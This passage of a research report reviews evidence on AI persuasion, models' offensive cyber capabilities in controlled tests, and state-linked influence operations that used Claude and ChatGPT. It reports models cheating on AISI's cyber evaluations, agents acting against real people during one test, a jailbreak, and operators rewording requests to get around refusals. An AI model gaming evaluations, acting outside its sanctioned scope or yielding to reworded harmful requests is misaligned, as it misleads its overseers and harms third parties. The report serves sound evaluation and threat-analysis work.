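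The evidence that personal tailoring makes AI more persuasive is weaker than the evidence for conversation. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no version added more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added more than two points.

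Those tests cover only tailoring in which a model adjusts its arguments to a stranger's profile. A fake persona that slowly befriends its target relies on trust instead. In the covert steering experiment, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had come to trust the assistant and 0.021 among the rest, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Participants also knew that they were talking to software in a study, whereas the target of a fake persona believes they are talking to a person.

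## Controlled tests of what models can do in cyberattacks

It is easier to test whether an attack works than whether an argument persuades, because code either gets into a system or fails. In early 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models solved just over a tenth of its apprentice-level security tasks. In December 2026, it reported that a model had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Trials comparing people with and without AI have had more mixed results, partly because careful trials take so long that newer models are released before the results appear.

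### Puzzles, networks and people

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. The tester hides a short piece of text, the "flag", behind a security weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. AISI has about 95 of these puzzles at four difficulty levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience. Apprentice puzzles require one to three years of security experience, and expert puzzles require more than ten. Puzzles are easy to repeat and score, but each one tests a narrow skill and always has a solution.

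A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete a series of linked steps. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the model starts inside a company network of about 20 machines, without any passwords, and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. Ranges test planning and persistence as well as technical skill, so the score alone doesn't show which of these a stalled model lacked.

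Neither test measures uplift. That requires a trial that gives AI to some people and not to others, preferably at random. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an early attempt, shows why random assignment matters. In that study, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both a search engine and the company's Llama 3 model. Everyone got the model second, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of practice, tiredness and any difference in difficulty between the challenges.

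### From apprentice to expert tasks

In 2025, the best models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level tasks reached 50%, and a model solved an expert-level task for the first time. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 had solved 52.4%. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error, and only 8 of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are expert-level.

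Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, so it had completed every range AISI then had. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better at The Last Ones, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

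Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw rather than find one.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, soon after companies began using Mythos Preview to check their software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for that work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false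 alarms.

### Shrinking doubling times

AISI also summarises progress as a time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though it was too early to tell whether they marked a new trend.

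The faster estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's suite is limited by a shortage of hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results can show that the model has passed the top of the scale but not by how far.

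### Newer models and harder targets

Testers have since moved to targets with no planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
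|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions weren't very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three grades, and GPT-6 Astra did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones, so the overall totals are more informative than the score for any one grade. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to the makers.

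The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which helps explain what OpenAI means by rating it "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI reserves that level for models that can develop working zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before release, the company said it could not rule out that the model had either ability, which is a weaker claim than saying it had observed one.

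AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and comes closer to the second part of that definition. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

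Although there were only 12 runs, the model succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 74%. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

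### Does AI make people better attackers?

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Half of the 157 participants, all below expert level, had access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each participant attempted simulated attacks that required several steps in sequence.

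On the easiest of three attacks, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder two, with or without AI. Most of the estimates, including those for speed, were not statistically significant. AI may still have had an effect, because dividing 157 people by both AI access and skill left small groups. If each group had 39 people and about half finished, even an 18-point gap could easily arise by chance. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI may have helped them mainly by getting them started.

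The result went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install the program could now do the same. That seems a fair inference, but they did not test it on novices. Some of the times and costs may also be too low, because one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

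Agents can also help people who already know how to attack. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied 40 penetration testers, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. After eight hours on identical test networks, the testers with AI averaged 65.95 on a score based on the number and severity of the weaknesses they demonstrated, compared with 26.75 for those without. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI found weaknesses on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without.

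The agent working alone scored 76, above the average for the testers it assisted, but it did not reach the internal network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI together can get further than either alone. They are probably right that people get further with AI than without it, but they mention only one run of the agent alone. Even if the agent had a 65% chance of getting inside, the same as the assisted testers, a single run would fail 35% of the time.

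AI also made the testers less careful about permission. Fifteen of the 20 who used AI probed machines outside the authorised area, compared with 2 of those who did not. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

It is unclear whether novices or experienced hackers gain most from AI. RAND's figures suggest novices may. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, experienced teams did better with AI agents while weaker teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

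### AI-written phishing

In phishing trials, researchers can count how many people actually click. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, recruited mostly through universities, into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
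|---|---|
| Generic spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person making corrections | 56% |

The AI and the experts tied, but with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 28 points in either direction. Their methods also differed. The experts wrote one message for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI searched the web for each recipient and wrote a personal message. The trial therefore shows that software can produce effective personal messages without the hours of human labour they used to require, but not that a model writes as well as an expert who has done the same research. The researchers estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

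The click rates are probably higher than a criminal would get. Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message from a stranger was less surprising than usual. They had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. A click is only the first step, since a victim still has to type in a password or open a file.

Other studies add little evidence about how often people click on phishing links. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do with messages they knew were simulated phishing, and *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) was a pilot with 25 targets. Models can also help defenders. In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 15%, which would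 be too high for an office inbox.

### Why the scores overstate what public products allow

Someone using a public chatbot or agent usually gets less help than these scores suggest. Anthropic explains that cyber evaluations normally run without the safeguards in released models because testers want to know what the model can do at its most dangerous. In the RAND trial, which used models that could refuse, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Newer safeguards are stronger. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards can still fail, as AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed.

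This reason for discounting the scores soon stops applying, however, because open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Safeguards barely interfered with those tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model whose weights were released in November had matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. So a closed model's score with its safeguards off is also a rough forecast of what anyone with enough computing power can run about half a year later.

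A more lasting problem is that most of AISI's ranges have no defenders, so setting off an alarm has no consequences for a model. The Last Ones also starts with the attacker already inside the network. A real security team might notice a clumsy intruder and shut it out long before step 32. Irregular's results suggest this matters, since evasion was the only kind of short task on which GPT-6 Astra barely improved.

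Models can also raise their scores by cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one evaluation took action against real people and organisations that summer. AISI tightened internet access before resuming most of its work in October, so scores from before and after that change may not be fully comparable.

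### Why the scores can also be too low

Testers limit how much computing a model may use on each task, which keeps costs down and makes results comparable. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that this limit can lead tests to greatly understate what a model can do. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gain more from a higher limit, so keeping it fixed also makes progress look slower. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

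Better agent software has a similar effect. In 2025, two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around one model raised its success rate on AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A well-funded attacker could spend far longer on this than a testing team that has to move on to the next model.

As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A model that completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The chance would probably be lower against a single real company, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and the network doesn't reset afterwards. The calculation applies better to a criminal who tries many companies and would accept access to any of them.

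Fully automated tests also leave out the skilled person who might be directing the model, and Yu and colleagues' trial suggests that such a person can make a large difference. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone omit the help that defenders get from the same models. They want future tests to include people who can detect and respond to intrusions. Such tests would be much more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill, so two laboratories could give the same model very different scores.

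## Influence operations found in AI companies' accounts

AI companies can read the accounts they ban, so their threat reports describe what propagandists actually asked for, which laboratory tests of models' abilities do not show. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described people who used their models to run a radio station, dozens of fake newsrooms and campaigns to harass dissidents. Much of what they asked for was editing, translation and office work. Most of their fake social media accounts reached few people, and the campaigns that spread further usually got their material into news outlets.

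### What the companies can see

A social media platform usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. An AI company can see it earlier, while people are still choosing targets and writing drafts, and can also see paperwork that would never appear online. The accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI banned contained employment contracts, staff assessments, sales pitches and progress reports to superiors. Such documents can reveal who is running a campaign better than its posts do. Iranian propagandists, for example, tried to hide by using foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

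After publication, the company has no special access to the material, so its investigators look for posts that match the model's output and check the public view counts. Anthropic matched some of Claude's work for Russian state media to published content, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air. It could not tell what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

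The propagandists' own figures are unreliable. A platform for manipulating Malaysian politics recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but it also let users order artificial views.

### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale, on which 6 is the highest category.

| Origin, according to Anthropic | Target | Main uses of Claude | Category |
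|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, linked to a former branch of the Wagner Group | Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Mainly the US, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Articles for fake news sites | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Malaysian voters | Software to target voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
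| People producing content for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global TV audience | Articles, screen captions, voiceover scripts | None given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreign audiences | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, posts | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | Invented news stories | 3 |
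| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonating an activist, profiling individuals | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Kenyan public | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics of the UAE's role in Sudan | Reports, ghost-written testimony, files on politicians | 3 |

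These ratings are rough, so a difference of one category between two operations means little. Under Nimmo's definitions, an operation on several platforms with no breakout belongs in Category 2. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

The category also doesn't measure the danger to individuals. The operation linked to the MEK rated only a 2, but the people behind it had an AI agent learn a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI agent. The group also sorted people inside Iran by details such as city, political views and arrest history. Someone in Iran who confided in the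 fake activist could be at risk even if nobody else saw the conversation.

### A radio station in Bangui

The operation with the highest rating produced daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator gave Claude a topic and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings. The talking points mostly favoured Russia, the Wagner Group of Russian mercenaries and the Central African government, and attacked France and the opposition. The operator told Claude to avoid formatting that looked machine-written, and the station presented the results as the work of local journalists.

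The operator also used Claude to manage the staff. Claude wrote contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with job descriptions, a scoring system for articles and a three-strike dismissal process. The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scores were politically weighted, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names.

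Claude refused the operator's most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. All Eyes On Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) reports that the station had accused a real person before. In May 2024, the station published a photograph of a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation under a headline about the arrest of an "American spy". Other media in the region repeated the accusation.

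Anthropic rated the operation Category 4, partly because the station broadcast its content every day. Category 4 normally means that propaganda has broken out into the mainstream media. But according to All Eyes On Wagner, the Wagner Group had created and funded this station in 2017, so the operation did not have to get its content past an independent editor. Local news outlets also carried the material, which is better evidence of a breakout, but Anthropic gives no audience figures.

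### Seventy newsrooms and one advertising agency

The French network had far more outlets but almost no audience. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented reporters, but they shared hosting. Their owners registered the domains within a ten-week period in mid-2025.

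Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The operators asked for a fixed format with set lengths and links to other articles on the same site, so that software could publish the results automatically and search engines would rank the sites higher. They sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, or moved a story to an unrelated region and dropped its original context.

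The network's political positions changed with its paying customers. Anthropic suspects that one or more of them had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but it could not identify them and found no evidence of government direction. On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Only 318 of the 8,913 articles Anthropic counted, less than 4%, were about the Congo, but the network's page of Congolese news was at one point its most popular.

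Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before it could build a real audience. But the sites went up in mid-2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably had several months to find readers. Its failure to do so suggests that easily produced articles were not enough to attract them.

### One operator with 29 accounts

A single operator in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, automated the production of false news. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the uprising of July 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

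The operator used a custom program to prompt Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions, which the operator probably gave to another company's model to draw. Other software turned the results into audio and video and scheduled YouTube uploads well in advance. The intended audience was rural party supporters who could not read well, and the operator asked for simple language "so even village people understand". An internal note contained the boast that "no one knows the news is fake".

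Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. A small team could have written that much by hand, but automation allowed one person to write it while also running the video production and the accounts. Anthropic found matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok but could not identify all the channels carrying them, so the number of villagers who watched is unknown.

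### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In OpenAI's best-known case, a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to politicians that would appear to come from foreign residents, and posts about the cost of living and American tariffs.

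ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report listed hashtags the campaign had launched, and OpenAI found one of them on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. The posts used cartoons and messages that matched the plan, and OpenAI's models did not appear to have produced them.

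Hardly anyone saw the posts that OpenAI found. The most-watched video had four views, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108. The user wrote in a report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI may have seen only a fraction of the activity.

The user's other reports described a much larger organisation that carried out "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, 300 people did this work in the user's province alone. According to another, a unit had by its own count published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

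However, a few threatening messages can silence someone even if the public never sees them. According to the reports, officers posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident abroad, hostile posters appeared near the homes of a critic's relatives, and some targets became less active or gave up. OpenAI could not confirm most of these claims.

### Posts about American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to write social media comments for fake American personas. The first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It posted that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills, often with links to real news stories on the subject. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and asked for cartoons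 that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping.

OpenAI rated the activity Category 1 and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. The Chinese police user had described a preference for Chinese models, and OpenAI does not know why the groups chose an American one to write about American AI.

OpenAI had an unusually direct interest in this story. Accounts connected to the second group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI also depends on data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. The company acknowledges that the operation exploited existing public concerns, and its finding that the operation reached almost no one gives no reason to think those concerns came from China.

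### Invented institutes and journalists

Some operations use institutions, rather than invented ordinary citizens, to appear credible. The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users in Russia asked ChatGPT for posts promoting the institute and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

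ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One paper on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Most of the promotional posts had few views, though related Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Russian institute, this one with real staff. The Social Research Center hired people in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of the research it published was their own work. The centre's supposed leader, Mia Clark, was a fake persona.

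The same Russian group also spread forgeries, some of which drew official responses. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. In Peru, the group claimed to have sent schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

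OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, its highest rating so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the group took credit for events it had nothing to do with. The press stories and official denials are therefore much better evidence of impact than the group's internal reports.

An Iranian operation in the same report used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles on about a dozen sites, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It rated the articles Category 4. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little response and which OpenAI rated only Category 2.

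OpenAI concludes from 30 operations that those that place stories in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. That is plausible, but the result is partly built into the Breakout Scale, on which any operation that gets into the mainstream media automatically rates at least Category 4.

A case from February 2026 gives clearer evidence that distribution matters more than the text. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and different X accounts posted six of them. One tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

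### What refusals changed

Few of the refusals in these reports ended an operation, but some blocked part of one. Claude would not name real people as militants, and ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. When the group behind the tariff posts asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system to monitor online critics, it gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

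Operators reworded other requests in milder language. The company behind the Malaysian platform sold a system for political manipulation covering all 222 of the country's parliamentary constituencies. Claude identified one of its dossiers as material for political defamation and objected to wording that suggested a psychological operation. The operators negotiated more neutral wording and continued to build the same system. In the Russian state media case, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

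Neutral wording can work because many of these tasks also have legitimate uses. A radio station may score its reporters' work, and a political campaign may study voters by constituency.

The campaign against Takaichi continued after ChatGPT refused to help. OpenAI doesn't know which tools the campaign used instead, but the user's reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines. The refusal may have slowed the campaign or lowered its quality, but no one can measure that without knowing what ChatGPT would have written.

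The reports probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because a propagandist who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate and would rarely make a notable case. But the companies also choose which refusals to publicise. Neither company gives the total number of requests that its model refused or accepted, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from these cases to compare with the laboratory tests.

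### Work that needed no jailbreak

Many of the requests were so ordinary that a refusal would have been surprising. The Russian group in Latin America mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the group use it to create campaign material. An employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude to write news tickers and screen captions. The Iranian institutions used Claude for planning documents, including arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

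Translation and editing helped operators pass as locals. In Argentina, a campaign run with help from a Pakistani contractor defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. Its operators translated articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish and removed long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A Russian operation in Africa also removed long dashes, and one Ghanaian site published an article garbled by their absence.

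This ordinary help still mattered, because a campaign needs progress reports and decent translations as much as slogans. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's view that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

The models did more in the Malaysian and Bangladeshi cases, where they helped build software that ran large parts of the operation. This let one person or a small firm do work that might otherwise have needed a team. But neither company measured how long the same work would have taken without AI, so their reports don't show how much the models helped.

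### Influence for hire

Several of these operations were businesses. Anthropic describes two in which an advertising or marketing firm sold political manipulation alongside ordinary commercial work. OpenAI suspected that a commercial contractor was behind the Iranian journalists. In 2025 it had already described Russian activity that combined propaganda in Africa with advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

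Hiring a contractor gives the client deniability, because an AI company that bans the contractor's account may be unable to tell from the prompts who the client was. Politicians who lack the skill to run fake accounts can also hire a contractor to do it. The Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

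Writing seems to be a small part of what influence operations cost. The user linked to Rybar edited proposals for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year and included local agents and large events. *Propaganda machine*, an investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, analysed leaked financial accounts from a Russian influence organisation. The organisation often spent more than $300,000 a month on getting articles published, and paid up to $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. A model can make an article almost free to write, but it doesn't reduce what an outlet charges to publish it.

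### How many operations did they miss?

Nobody knows how representative the companies' reported cases are. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI reported 30 operations in two and a half years, or about one a month, which could be most of the influence operations on ChatGPT or a tiny share of them.

Undetected operations probably differ from the published ones. Investigators more easily catch people who mention their employers, reuse templates or publish the model's text unchanged. A careful group that asks for only a few translations, or one that uses an open-weight model, may never attract attention. The published cases may therefore make propagandists look clumsier and more dependent on commercial models than they are.

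Some of the companies' cases overlap. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to people whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. If two companies searched independently, the overlap between their cases could be used to estimate how many operations they both missed, just as biologists estimate an animal population from how many of the same animals turn up in two separate catches. But the companies share leads. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator, and one from Meta led OpenAI to the Russian articles in Africa.

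The companies also have an incentive to emphasise thwarted propaganda campaigns, which advertise their vigilance, and foreign adversaries, which attract more interest than local marketing firms. OpenAI presents its reports as part of an effort to build "democratic AI". Neither company publishes the full conversations, so readers depend on each company's choice of examples and its judgement about who was responsible.

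AI companies sometimes summarize their findings more confidently than the evidence supports. In its list of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its case study on the United Arab Emirates, it says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The case study's more cautious account is safer to rely on.

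### What outsiders have confirmed

The reports deserve more trust where other people have found the same thing. The Central African case has the strongest support. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a former Wagner branch. Forbidden Stories reports that 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents identify the radio station as a key player and include a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, partly to finance the station. The station has dismissed an earlier investigation by the same journalists as "false allegations". IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) found that Politology's documents repeatedly mention help from Russia's foreign intelligence service.

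This evidence is not fully independent of Anthropic's report, because All Eyes On Wagner gave the company its first tip and helped identify the people involved. But the leaked papers came from inside the organisation, and they support Anthropic's account of who was behind the station. They can't confirm what the operator asked Claude to do.

OpenAI's October report also suggests a link to Politology. According to Johnson, the Russian group in Latin America asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian body. This does not prove a link, and OpenAI did not formally attribute the operation. But the leaked accounts show that Politology paid for articles in Argentina, one of the countries the group targeted.

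In the Takaichi case, the hashtag is good evidence because it was rare and appeared online at the time given in the user's report. The user also described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, which matches a hoax that Voice of America reported in 2023. This match is weaker evidence, since anyone could have read the news story, but it shows that the harassment was real.

Journalists have checked parts of other cases. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers say the Burke Institute falsely listed them as affiliates. Their statements confirm the deception but not its Russian origin. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identified some of the outlets that had carried the Iranian articles. One was the community section of the American political site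 Daily Kos, which publishes these posts without prior staff review. Because some outlets publish without an editor's approval, the figure of almost 100 articles overstates how many editors the Iranians fooled.

*Cheap Tricks*, a report by the online network analysis company Graphika, describes AI-enabled operations that mass-produce crude content and get minimal engagement on publicly visible measures. This outside evidence supports the AI companies' low estimates of fake accounts' reach.

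## AI-made disinformation found by outside investigators

Academics, journalists, monitoring groups and governments, unlike AI companies, start with material that is already online. They can measure how much a campaign publishes and sometimes how far it spreads, but they usually have to infer whether a language model was involved. One unusually detailed study found that a Russian-linked news site published more than twice as much after it started using a language model, and that its articles remained about as persuasive as before. During the 2026 US midterm elections, Russian groups posted a lot of AI-made material, and some AI tools repeated a false claim from it, but there is no good evidence that the material changed the results.

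### How outsiders infer AI use

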